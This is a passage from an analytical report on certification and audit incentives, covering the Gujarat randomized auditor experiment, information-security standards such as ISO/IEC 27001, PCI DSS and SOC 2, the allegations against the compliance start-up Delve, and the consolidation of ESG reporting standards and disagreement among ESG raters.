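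After Edelman drafted the study, BBBOnLine closed its stricter privacy seal to new applicants, apparently because too few sites had joined. It had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applications. The closure is consistent with lenient schemes taking business from strict ones, but slow processing could also have kept applicants away. Edelman did not trace individual sites from one seal to the other, so the study shows that a lax seal attracted bad sites, but not that those sites compared seals and chose the laxer one.

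### Changing who pays the auditor in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides stronger evidence, because researchers changed the auditors' incentives and observed the results. Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the plant chose and paid. Under rules that looked strict, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its licence.

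Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on all 473 plants eligible for these audits in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. They assigned about half the plants at random to the new system, and the rest carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers, not the plant, chose the auditor, at random.
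- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Auditors' reports under the old system were unreliable. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported that 93 per cent of ordinary plants were within the legal limit, but when the measurements were repeated, 59 per cent of readings were above it. Auditors reported 73 per cent of plants as just under the limit, where a false reading would attract the least attention. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings falsely showed compliance. Ordinary plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper sampling at a typical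 textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

Auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report compliance under the new system. Firms that worked for plants in both groups at once reported more honestly under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement didn't depend on recruiting better auditors.

Six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The difference was clear for water pollution but not for air pollution. Part of it came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and limiting the influence of the highest readings reduced the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Duflo and colleagues suggest that the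 dirtiest plants cut their pollution most because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. Those plants were still over the limit afterwards.

The experiment can't show which part of the package mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They expected the parts to depend on one another. For example, a higher fee without repeat measurements could have made falsifying reports more profitable.

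Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its audit scheme. Software has assigned auditors there since 2015, and plants pay a fixed fee, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research centre to which Duflo and colleagues belong. India's national Environment Audit Rules of August 2025 also use random selection, but Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* points out that they don't require anyone to publish the audit reports. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs pooled fees, so that plants stop paying their auditors directly.

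### When reputation, expertise and price protect strictness

Defenders of competition reply that a lax certifier will lose its reputation. This holds when somebody discovers a mistake, traces it to the certifier and can take business away from it. Suppose a certifier earns $30,000 by passing an unsound firm, and there is a 2 per cent chance that a later failure will be traced to the certifier. Passing the firm is profitable on average unless exposure would cost the certifier more than $1.5 million. A large accounting firm has that much to lose, but a new certifier with few clients may not.

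There is some evidence for the reply from Gujarat. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the accuracy of 17 auditors chosen by the plants they audited. Fifteen understated pollution on average, seven of them by a statistically significant amount, but a few were accurate and stayed in business. The head of the regulator said that it knew which auditors were good and which were bad. Plants whose auditor ranked three-quarters of the way up for accuracy received about 22 per cent fewer costly penalties than plants whose auditor ranked a quarter of the way up. A good auditor may have served as a signal to the regulator, though cleaner plants may also have chosen better auditors. Reputation kept a few honest auditors in business, but it didn't make the typical audit reliable.

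A related reply is that expert buyers read the report behind the certificate. That works when the report contains the test results and the buyer is important enough to refuse the supplier. Gujarat's regulator had the power to close plants, yet it reviewed most audit reports only as a formality because it didn't believe them, so auditors had little reason to fear a careful reader. An expert buyer of AI can also ask whether another assessor has refused the supplier or the supplier has abandoned an earlier application, which a certificate doesn't show. Putting the answer in the contract would give that buyer much of the benefit of published refusals.

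If buyers value strictness, strict schemes can also charge more, and good suppliers will pay to stand apart from bad ones. In Gujarat, the same step up the accuracy ranking went with audit fees about 12 per cent higher, but with only 17 auditors the difference was not statistically significant. The website seals don't support the argument, since BBBOnLine charged up to $7,000 a year for the stricter seal and TRUSTe charged up to $7,999. A strict scheme can charge more only if somebody who matters to the supplier can see that it is strict and rewards it, as Gujarat's regulator seems to have done. In forestry, campaigners and large retailers played that part, which may be why the industry's lenient scheme became stricter instead of driving out its rival.

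### Too many frameworks, or the wrong paymaster

Plants in Gujarat had no choice of framework because one regulator set the limits, the reporting format and the auditors' qualifications, but false reports were still common. The allegations against Delve, a compliance start-up, also concern audits under established security standards. The number of frameworks may therefore not be what makes certificates unreliable.

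| | Supplier chooses and pays the assessor | Someone else chooses and pays |
|---|---|---|
| **One framework** | Supplier can look for a lenient assessor | Supplier has little to shop for |
| **Several frameworks** | Supplier can look for lenient rules and a lenient assessor | Supplier can still look for lenient rules |

A single framework with five assessors also gives a supplier five tries at certification. ISO/IEC 42001 is one formal standard, but each client picks its own certifier. Merging every private AI framework into it would save suppliers paperwork and make certificates easier to compare, but a supplier could still look for a lenient certifier. Under AIUC-1, AIUC runs the technical tests itself, so a supplier can't choose a more lenient tester within the scheme, though it can still choose its auditor or another framework.

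Having several frameworks does make the problem harder to fix. Gujarat could impose random assignment because the law required its plants to submit an audit, but most AI certification is voluntary. If one scheme began assigning assessors at random and paying them from a common fund, suppliers that expected to fail could move to a rival that still let them choose their assessors. The scheme would keep the suppliers that were confident of passing, and its certificate would become more informative, but only customers who knew about the change would benefit. To stop suppliers from leaving, a regulator or a group of large buyers would have to require the same arrangement under every framework they accept.

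## What happened with information-security standards

Between the early 1990s and 2011, four separate efforts in information security produced texts that whole industries or groups of countries now share.

| Shared text | What came before it | What brought people together | Time taken | What stayed separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Security manuals inside individual British companies | A government department, then the standards bodies | 12 years (1993–2005) | National control catalogues, and each company's choice of controls |
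| PCI DSS, for payment cards | Five card brands' programmes | Shops that accepted several cards, and the brands' power over them | About three and a half years (2001–2004) | Each brand's deadlines, categories and penalties |
| Common Criteria, for products | American, European and Canadian criteria | Vendors and governments that wanted one evaluation to count in several countries | About six years (1993–1999) | National schemes, and recognition of the higher levels |
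| SOC 2, for service companies | One accounting report, SAS 70 | Years of people using SAS 70 for the wrong purpose | 19 years (1992–2011) | ISO/IEC 27001, which many companies hold as well |

### From Shell's manual to ISO/IEC 27001

In the early 1990s Britain's Department of Trade and Industry brought together large companies to write down how they protected information. Shell contributed its internal security manual, and the other participants included BT, Marks & Spencer and Midland Bank. Their code of practice came out in 1993, and BSI turned it into British Standard 7799 in 1995.

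The code gave advice, which an auditor can't easily check, so in 1998 BSI added a second part with requirements for a management system. ISO and IEC adopted the advice as ISO/IEC 17799 in 2000, although several countries voted against it. The requirements became ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005.

This history partly supports the case for private frameworks, because good practice started inside a company and then spread around the world through a public process. But Shell's business was selling oil, so it lost nothing when competitors used its security manual. A consultancy that wins clients with its own framework has more to lose from merging it with others.

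The shared text also left companies a lot of freedom. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls in its annex, and a company records which ones it applies and why it leaves out the others. The company also decides which part of its business the certificate covers. ISO counted more than 70,000 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates at the end of 2022, so companies have converged on the wording. But two certified companies can still protect their data very differently. ISO/IEC 42001 follows the same design for AI.

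Other catalogues also remained in use. US agencies still use NIST's list of security controls. Germany's information-security agency kept its own detailed method, IT-Grundschutz, and offers ISO/IEC 27001 certificates based on it.

### Five card brands and one rulebook

Visa, MasterCard, American Express, Discover and JCB each had a security programme for the shops and processors that handled their cards. Visa's US programme became mandatory in 2001. A shop that accepted all five cards could face five overlapping sets of requirements for the same tills and databases. In December 2004 the brands agreed on a shared Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), and in 2006 they set up a joint council to maintain it.

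The card brands managed this quickly because there were only five of them and they had power over everyone else. Their rules bind the banks that process card payments, and the banks pass them on to shops by contract. A shop that refuses to comply can lose the ability to take cards. Few people selling AI governance frameworks have similar power over their users.

The card brands merged their security requirements but still enforce them separately. Each brand decides which merchants need an outside assessment and what happens to those that fail. Large merchants generally hire a council-approved assessor, while many small ones complete a self-assessment questionnaire.

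Several companies suffered very large thefts soon after passing security assessments. An assessor passed Heartland Payment Systems in April 2008, the same year criminals were collecting data on about 130 million cards from its network. Target's chief executive said the retailer was certified in September 2013, about two months before intruders began stealing 40 million card numbers.

Visa said in 2009 that investigators had never found a breached company to be compliant with PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, at the time of its breach. That may be true, but an investigator who already knows about a theft will look hard for a broken rule, and PCI DSS has many rules. Companies also drift out of compliance between assessments. Verizon's *2020 Payment Security Report* found that only 27.9 per cent of the organisations its assessors examined were still fully compliant at an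 interim check in 2019. At that rate, about 72 per cent of breached companies would be non-compliant even if compliance made no difference. Ten breached companies in a row would then all be non-compliant about 4 per cent of the time, so a long unbroken run would be some evidence that compliance helps prevent breaches, provided that the investigators had judged compliance before they knew about the breach.

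### One evaluation for several governments

The US Department of Defense published criteria for secure computer systems in 1983, in a document known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom combined their national criteria into a European set in 1991, and Canada wrote its own. A vendor that wanted to sell the same operating system to several governments might need a separate evaluation for each. The governments began merging the criteria in 1993, and ISO and IEC published the result, the Common Criteria, in 1999. By then five countries had agreed to accept one another's certificates.

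The merger also settled who would pay for evaluations. The US government had carried out Orange Book evaluations at its own expense, and the process was slow. Under the European system, vendors chose and paid a licensed laboratory, and this became the usual arrangement for the Common Criteria. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Ross Anderson (2001) argued that vendors would look for the laboratory that would evaluate their product least strictly. Laboratories could lose their licences for poor work, but Anderson doubted that this threat would outweigh the commercial pressure.

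Two British card terminals show that a product can be approved and still be easy to attack. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson describe opening the terminals and using simple tools, including a bent paper clip, to tap the line carrying card details and PINs. Visa had approved both terminals. The British banks' trade association had also described such terminals as evaluated under the Common Criteria, but the country's official scheme had not certified them. Most shoppers, and probably most shopkeepers, would have missed the difference between "evaluated" and "certified".

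The Common Criteria has seven assurance levels, which indicate how thoroughly evaluators examined a product, not how much protection it offers. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that evaluations up to the fourth level could take as long as two years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. By the time a certificate arrived, the vendor could have replaced the version it covered. The office also found that the US programme lacked measures of its effectiveness, which made it hard to tell what benefits the spending had produced.

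In 2014 the participating countries narrowed their agreement to recognise one another's certificates. They now accept them only up to the second level, unless the product follows a jointly written profile that specifies how to test that type of product. The profiles made testing more consistent, which the shared criteria alone had not done. In February 2025 the EU began applying its own certification scheme, based on the same criteria.

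### An accounting report that people took for a security certificate

The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, issued SAS 70 in 1992 for use in financial audits. If a company outsourced its payroll, the accountants who audited its financial statements needed to know whether the payroll firm's figures were reliable. Under SAS 70, an accountant could examine the payroll firm once and write a report for all of its clients' auditors.

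Data centres and internet companies later showed customers SAS 70 reports as evidence of good security, and some called themselves "SAS 70 certified", although no such certification existed. The service company chose its own control objectives, so a data centre could leave out an awkward subject such as recovery from a fire and still get a clean report.

In 2011 the AICPA divided this work into two kinds of report. SOC 1 reports kept the original financial purpose, while SOC 2 reports cover a service company's security and, if the company chooses, the availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy of its systems. A SOC 2 Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often several months. Accountants now had common criteria to apply, though each company still wrote its own controls to meet them.

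SAS 70 had no direct rival for most of the time it was in use, so competition can't explain why it misled people. Customers wanted a security certificate, suppliers had a document that looked like one, and neither had much reason to ask what it covered. The AICPA owned the text and could withdraw it alone, which would have been harder for a committee of competing owners, but it still took almost two decades to do so.

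### Why HITRUST lasted

The American scheme HITRUST has remained proprietary. Healthcare and technology companies founded the organisation behind it in 2007, and it published its framework in 2009. The US health-privacy law HIPAA requires safeguards for patients' data but offers no official certificate, so hospitals and insurers had no standard certificate to ask for. HITRUST combined HIPAA's requirements with material from ISO/IEC 27001, NIST and PCI DSS, and sold certification against the resulting framework.

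In 2015 five health insurers, including UnitedHealth Group and Humana, told thousands of suppliers to get a HITRUST certificate within two years. Suppliers that disliked the cost could have looked for an easier scheme, but they would have had trouble selling to those insurers.

A supplier seeking HITRUST certification still hires an outside assessor, but HITRUST reviews the assessor's work and decides whether to issue the certificate, much as AIUC does for AI agents. This should make a careless assessor less useful to a weak supplier. Like AIUC, though, HITRUST earns money when more companies seek its certificates. In 2023 it added an entry-level certificate with 44 requirements, which gives small suppliers an affordable start and buyers another level to distinguish.

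The insurers' demand explains why HITRUST survived beside cheaper schemes, but not whether its certificates keep patients' data safe.

### Why the text was the easier part

Each of these mergers gave people an immediate reason to agree because it saved them money. Shops dealt with one card programme instead of five, and vendors could use one evaluation in several countries. More thorough testing brings no such immediate saving. If an assessor spends another week testing a shop's network, the shop pays for the time and may have more problems to fix, while most of the benefit goes to cardholders and banks, who never learn about the fraud that the testing prevented.

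Assessors also need supervision every year, while a text needs no further negotiation until its next edition. Under all four shared texts, the company or vendor being assessed usually still picks and pays the assessor, so merging the texts did not remove the incentive for certification shopping.

### Did certified companies suffer fewer breaches?

The available figures mostly favour certification, but none comes from an experiment. The Ponemon Institute's *2011 PCI DSS Compliance Trends Study* surveyed 670 IT practitioners. Among those who described their organisation as compliant, 64 per cent reported no breach of card data in the previous two years, compared with 38 per cent of the others. Respondents judged their own compliance and breaches, and the study's sponsor, Imperva, sold security products.

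HITRUST reports that 0.64 per cent of organisations with its certificates had a breach over 2022 and 2023. This rate is low, but there is no comparable figure for similar suppliers without a certificate, and HITRUST relies on certified organisations to report their breaches.

Insurance claims are better evidence because policyholders have a financial reason to report a loss. Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that began in 2014, certifies five basic safeguards: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access control and protection against malware. The government says that organisations with these safeguards make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims.

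All three comparisons are subject to selection bias, because careful companies are more likely to seek certificates. Suppose 1,000 companies include 500 careful ones, with a 2 per cent chance of a breach each year, and 500 careless ones, with a 6 per cent chance. If 400 careful companies and 100 careless ones get certified, the certified group will average 14 breaches a year and the uncertified group 26, so certification will appear to cut breaches by almost half even if it has no effect.

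Selection would have to be much stronger than this to produce the whole Cyber Essentials figure, making uncertified organisations 12.5 times as likely to claim for reasons unrelated to the scheme. Some of the difference is therefore probably real, especially since basic updates and access controls do stop common attacks. The figure doesn't separate the effect of the controls from that of certification, since a company could install the same five safeguards without applying for a certificate.

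Nobody can yet say with much confidence how far ISO/IEC 27001, PCI DSS or SOC 2 reduces breaches, because there seems to be no security study like the randomized audit experiment in Gujarat. A government that pays for small firms' certification could run one by holding a lottery when too many firms apply, then comparing the later losses of firms that won with those of firms that didn't.

### Delve and the leaked reports

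In 2026 Delve, a compliance start-up, faced allegations that, if true, would show SOC 2 checking failing on a large scale. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve after dropping out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It sold software and support to companies that needed SOC 2 reports or ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, and promised to get them ready in days. Sherry writes in *The Delve Scandal*, a report for the business magazine Inc., that investors valued Delve at $300 million in July 2025 and that Kocalar claimed more than 1,000 customers in January 2026.

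Both sides accept that there was a leak. In late December 2025, an anonymous sender emailed hundreds of clients to say that a spreadsheet linking to their confidential audit reports was public and that the reports were fraudulent. Kaushik told clients that human error had exposed a document containing client information and links to draft audit reports. He called the fraud accusation false and assured them that their reports were valid.

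On 18 March 2026 a writer using the name DeepDelver, who claims to work for a former Delve client, published a long analysis of the leaked files. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) accuses the company of inventing evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them. The files included 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type II.

DeepDelver found the same sentence about security software on company devices in 493 of the 494 reports, and the same oddly worded description of cloud infrastructure in 493. Another sentence, with a grammatical mistake, appears in 492. Many accounts of the case repeat the broader claim that 493 of the reports were nearly identical, but these counts don't measure how similar whole reports are. They show that the reports share a template, which isn't proof of fraud.

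DeepDelver found that in all 259 Type II reports, the auditor reported being unable to test the same four controls because the relevant events hadn't happened. According to the reports, none of the 259 companies had a security incident, made significant changes to key staff or lost a customer during the audit period.

Some of this would be possible for one small start-up over three months. Suppose each company had a 95 per cent chance of losing no customers in its audit period, independently of the others. The chance that all 259 lost none would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about two in a million. If each company's chance were 99 per cent, the chance for all 259 would still be only about 7 per cent.

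The fourth control was cyber insurance. According to the files, the auditor couldn't test it because no cyber incidents had occurred, but an auditor can check for insurance by asking to see the policy. The same mistake appears in 259 reports, which suggests that someone copied it.

DeepDelver also describes drafts that already contained the auditor's verdict and test results before the client had supplied a description of its systems. If auditors signed such reports without doing their own tests, they broke the profession's rules on independence. If the results were placeholders that auditors later checked and replaced, the drafts look careless but not necessarily fraudulent. The leaked drafts alone don't show which happened, but the final reports and the auditors' working papers could.

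### The alleged role of the audit firms

An independent accounting firm signs each SOC 2 report, and fabricated evidence would normally have to pass its checks. DeepDelver, an anonymous author, alleges that more than 99 per cent of Delve's clients in the preceding six months used either Accorp or Gradient, and that these firms approved reports without proper checks. The post also alleges that Delve's auditors are Indian firms operating through American shell companies.

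Delve gave a different account on 20 March. Sherry reports that Delve said clients could bring their own auditor or choose one from a network of independent, accredited firms that other compliance platforms also used. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve also said that it doesn't issue compliance reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions.

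Even by its own account, Delve both prepared clients for audits and introduced many of them to auditors. An audit firm that gets much of its work from one such company has a reason to please that company, which usually means passing its clients quickly.

The price in DeepDelver's account should also have worried the buyer. Delve first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2 and eventually accepted $6,000, including ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if everything else was free, $6,000 would pay the testers only $30 an hour. DeepDelver says that the buyer received only an automated scan, and that it adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it didn't have time to rewrite them. DeepDelver was therefore a participant, which makes some details more credible but also gives the author a reason to blame Delve.

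According to DeepDelver, many large companies accepted the resulting report without reading it, but others asked for evidence such as the penetration-test results, and the author's company lost deals because it couldn't answer their requests. So some expert buyers catch weak assurance, but a supplier can still profit from buyers who only check that a report exists. Investors may also have been affected. Corporate Compliance Insights writes that at least one public company reportedly mentioned a SOC 2 Type II audit in its US securities filings on the basis of a Delve report.

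### The denial and Y Combinator's response

Delve defended the similarities by saying that modern compliance platforms commonly offer a fixed set of controls, and that its templates were starting points for clients to review and change. This reasonably explains the similar lists of controls, but not the identical findings about whether those controls worked.

The founders went further in a video on 3 April, calling the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" that mixed invented claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Some commentators had wondered whether a competitor was behind the posts, but nobody seems to have produced evidence of that.

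Several clients left or ordered new checks. The voice-software company Wispr Flow said an internal audit had found gaps between its policies and its practice, and the AI phone-agent company Bland hired an independent auditor, according to Sherry. The coding company Lovable said it had already switched to the rival platform Vanta in late 2025. Wispr Flow's gaps are consistent with the allegations, but companies with honest auditors also find gaps.

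Around the same time, Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, removed Delve from its public directory. *The Delve Scandal* (2026), published by the privacy-software vendor Captain Compliance, reproduces what it describes as a leaked internal message from Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan. In the message, Tan says Y Combinator had asked Delve to leave because founders in Y Combinator need to be able to trust one another. Kocalar described the separation as "parting ways".

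Y Combinator's decision isn't a finding about the audits. DeepDelver had also accused Delve of presenting another start-up's open-source software as its own, and Captain Compliance reports that people saw this as a betrayal of a fellow Y Combinator founder. That dispute alone could explain why Y Combinator's message was about trust between founders.

No court, regulator or professional body appears to have published a finding on the fraud allegations. The AICPA has come closest, with a notice that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor. The notice doesn't name Delve. The AICPA promises to act if any of its members failed to meet professional standards, weren't enrolled in peer review or had no licence.

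### How the accountants' institute responded

The AICPA was worried about rushed SOC 2 work before DeepDelver's post. Its magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, published an article on 1 February 2026 about promises of "fast and easy" reports. In April it followed with an article on the ethical risks of working with tool providers and a podcast on quick audits. The Delve case therefore did not cause all of the later changes, though it surely made them more urgent.

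The most relevant change is to peer review, in which one accounting firm examines another's work. AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) says enrolled firms must have a review every three years. A reviewer who reads only one SOC 2 file can't see that the firm has given fifty other clients the same conclusions.

In May 2026 the AICPA alerted reviewers to this problem. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reviewers should find out how a firm uses outside platforms and whether its timetables are realistic. If something looks wrong, they may select about five engagements led by different partners and compare the risk assessments, sample sizes, tests and reports. Identical work that ignores each client's risks counts as "nonconforming", meaning it falls short of professional standards in at least one material respect. The firm may then have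 to change its quality controls or pay for an outside review of completed work.

From 1 June the AICPA also planned to contact the leaders of scheduled reviews of firms with SOC 2 clients and help them choose which engagements to examine. For some reviews, a specialist checks the reviewer's conclusions. A shared standard can't provide this kind of supervision by itself. Comparing five files is an easy way to find the kind of copying that DeepDelver described.

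Three years is still a long wait for a peer review. Lema, a company that sells supplier-risk software, argues that a new accounting firm can sell reports before anyone has reviewed its work. This gap is hard to remove because even honest new firms must complete some audits before there is anything to review. A buyer can reduce the risk by asking for the firm's latest peer-review report, or asking why it doesn't have one.

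The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria. In 2016, the Journal of Accountancy reported an earlier proposal that led to the 2017 criteria. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) describes new guidance on applying them. The latest draft would reorganise the criteria and merge overlapping ones. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft adds points on AI governance, monitoring of AI models, manipulated prompts and poisoned training data.

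If the AICPA approves the draft after comments close in January 2027, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier. In November 2026 the AICPA opened a second consultation, on the criteria for describing a service company's system in a SOC 2 report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). DeepDelver found the repeated sentences in the system descriptions of the leaked reports. The AICPA's joint assurance offering with AIUC is in a pilot and should launch fully in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

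Better criteria will help an auditor who does the work, but one who signs whatever a platform sends can copy conclusions about prompt manipulation as easily as those about cyber insurance. The May guidance to peer reviewers therefore addresses the Delve allegations more directly than the new text does. But the guidance has limited reach. The AICPA can discipline its members and help government regulators, and accreditation bodies can supervise ISO/IEC 27001 certifiers, but neither supervises the software company that prepares the evidence and recommends the auditor.

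## What happened with ESG standards and ratings

In sustainable investment, rival standards have also merged, and researchers have measured how much raters disagree about the same companies. ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, and covers matters such as carbon emissions, workplace safety and board independence. An ESG disclosure standard specifies what a company should report on these matters. An ESG rating is an outside firm's judgement of how well the company handles them. A heavy polluter can follow a disclosure standard perfectly by reporting all of its pollution and still deserve a bad rating.

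### Six bodies and one board

Before 2021, six organisations did most to shape what companies disclosed.

| Body | Began | Main backers | What it asked companies for | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) | 1997 | Ceres, a US coalition of investors and environmental groups, and the Tellus Institute | Their effects on the economy, the environment and people | Still independent |
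| CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project | 2000 | Institutional investors | Answers to a yearly questionnaire, at first about carbon | Still independent |
| Climate Disclosure Standards Board (CDSB) | 2007 | Businesses and environmental groups, with CDP as host | Climate information in the main annual report | Joined the IFRS Foundation in January 2022 |
| International Integrated Reporting Council (IIRC) | 2010 | Accountants' bodies, GRI and a project of the then Prince of Wales | One report on how they create value over time | Merged with SASB in June 2021 |
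| Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) | 2011 | US foundations and investors | The figures that matter to investors in each industry | Merged with the IIRC in June 2021 |
| Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) | 2015 | The Financial Stability Board, at the G20's request | Climate risks and how they manage them | Disbanded in October 2023 |

The requests overlapped but were not identical. A drinks company might describe its effect on local rivers for GRI, answer CDP's questions about water risk, and calculate how much of its water came from dry regions for SASB.

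SASB and the IIRC merged to form the Value Reporting Foundation. By then, the IFRS Foundation, which oversees accounting standards used in more than 140 jurisdictions, was already preparing a larger merger. It had begun consulting on a sustainability board in late 2020, and *IFRS Foundation creates new sustainability standards board* (IAS Plus, 2021) reports that a technical working group began preparing for the new board in March 2021. On 3 November 2021, at the UN climate summit in Glasgow, the IFRS Foundation announced the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB). The CDSB joined on 31 January 2022, and the Value Reporting Foundation followed that August. The ISSB issued its first two standards, one general and one on climate, in June 2023.

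Accounting Today's *IFRS Foundation forms International Sustainability Standards Board, consolidates VRF and CDSB* describes the merger as a response to demands from investors, who used the reports, and from IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators. IOSCO also supported the drafting, and the G20's leaders and the Financial Stability Board welcomed the plan. The ISSB can't make companies report, so its standards are binding only where governments or stock exchanges adopt them.

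The Big Four accounting networks also helped by working with the World Economic Forum on a common set of ESG metrics in 2020, which the ISSB drew on. All four expected to audit the same kind of report, which may be why they cooperated on ESG but publish separate AI governance frameworks.

### Who the report is for

The merger did not resolve a disagreement over what counts as material, meaning important enough to report. The ISSB's standards are written for investors and lenders, so companies report sustainability matters that could affect their own prospects. GRI asks companies to report their significant effects on people and the environment, whether or not those effects cost the company anything. The European Union asks for both, an approach called double materiality.

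Suppose a bottling plant pumps so much groundwater that the wells in a nearby village run dry. If the plant's own supply is at risk, investors need to know, and all three sets of rules call for disclosure. If the plant has a deep well and a secure licence, the village's loss may never affect its profits. The GRI and EU rules would still call for the company to report it, but the ISSB's would do so only if protests, lawsuits or new rules might follow.

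Supporters of the narrower test say that it gives companies and auditors a clear question, and that serious harm usually becomes a financial risk eventually. The second point is often true, but a village may have been without water for years by then. The wider test requires longer reports and harder judgements about which effects are significant.

GRI (2021) welcomed the ISSB but didn't join it, and in 2022 the two organisations agreed to coordinate their work. The bodies that merged already wrote mainly for investors, so merging required little change. GRI wrote for a wider public and would have had to change its purpose. AI frameworks are similarly divided, because an insurer cares mainly about the policyholder's losses and a public body cares about harm to anyone. A crosswalk can match the wording of their frameworks, but the insurer and the public body would still want to protect different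 people.

### How the EU cut its own standard

The EU went further than the ISSB by making disclosure compulsory. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 covered all large companies and nearly all listed ones, and the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) of 2023 specified what they had to report.

The EU began cutting the new rules before most of those companies had published anything under them. On 26 February 2025 the European Commission proposed a simplification package, Omnibus I. Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained* (2026) describes it as part of a wider programme to cut companies' reporting obligations by 25 per cent, and those of small and medium-sized companies by 35 per cent. In April 2025 the EU postponed the start dates for companies that hadn't yet begun reporting. The Omnibus I directive took effect on 18 March 2026.

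Only companies with more than 1,000 employees and turnover above €450 million now have to report. XBRL International's *CSRD revisions and digital reporting update from the European Commission* estimates that this exempts about 85 per cent of the companies previously covered and leaves around 6,500, which implies that the old rules would have applied to about 43,000. Exempt companies can use a voluntary standard.

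Those 6,500 companies also have less to report. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026) revises the ESRS. The Commission adopted it on 3 July 2026, after EFRAG, its adviser on reporting standards, advised cutting the mandatory datapoints (single items of information) by 61 per cent. According to XBRL International's *Revised ESRS become law*, the regulation came into force on 10 November 2026 and applies to financial years starting from January 2027, though companies may use it a year early.

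Standards can improve when they are shortened. The revised ESRS favour numbers over narrative, which should make companies easier to compare, and they keep double materiality. Other changes give companies more discretion. A company may withhold information that would seriously harm its commercial position, and it may choose between two methods of deciding which emissions are its own. If it runs a refinery that another firm controls financially, the refinery's emissions count under one method but not the other. Allowing this choice brought the ESRS closer to global standards, as the Commission intended, but two similar companies can now report different totals.

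EFRAG estimated that its draft would save companies and their suppliers about €4.7 billion between 2027 and 2031. It found the loss to people who use the information hard to quantify, so it described that loss mainly in words. When only the saving is quantified, the comparison will tend to favour cutting disclosure requirements, even if the loss is large.

The EU also weakened the checks on companies' sustainability reports. The Brussels Times' *Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as EU drafts oversight standards* (2026) reports that Omnibus I removed the option of later requiring "reasonable assurance", which is close to a full audit. Companies need only "limited assurance", in which the reviewer does less work and states that they found nothing to suggest the report was wrong.

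Legislators made these changes in response to worries about cost, not because of a rival framework. The ESRS were the only standard that EU law accepted for this purpose, so companies could not have switched to an easier one. WU Vienna begins its timeline of the cuts with Mario Draghi's September 2024 report on European competitiveness, and competition between economies probably played a part. A single compulsory standard can therefore lose much of its reach without competition between frameworks.

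### Six raters and 924 companies

Investors can buy ratings instead of reading thousands of reports. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the 2014 ratings of 924 companies by six agencies: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI.

The correlation between pairs of these agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean that two agencies' ratings rose and fell exactly together and 0 that they were unrelated. Agreement was no higher on the separate components, with average correlations of 0.53 for environmental ratings, 0.42 for social ones and 0.30 for governance. By comparison, credit ratings from different agencies correlate at about 0.99. If ESG ratings followed a bell curve, a company that one agency rated 1.5 standard deviations above average, which is in the top tenth, would have about a one-in-six chance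 of being rated below average by another.

Berg and colleagues wanted to know how much of this disagreement came from each of three sources:

- **Scope:** one agency considers lobbying and another ignores it.
- **Measurement:** both consider labour practices, but one looks at staff turnover and the other at court cases.
- **Weight:** both measure the same things in the same way, but one counts labour practices more heavily.

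The researchers first sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water, corruption and product safety, and then estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category. Their estimates accounted for between 79 and 99 per cent of the variation in the agencies' ratings. They could then recalculate each pair of ratings with the same weights, or without the categories that only one agency used, and see how much disagreement remained.

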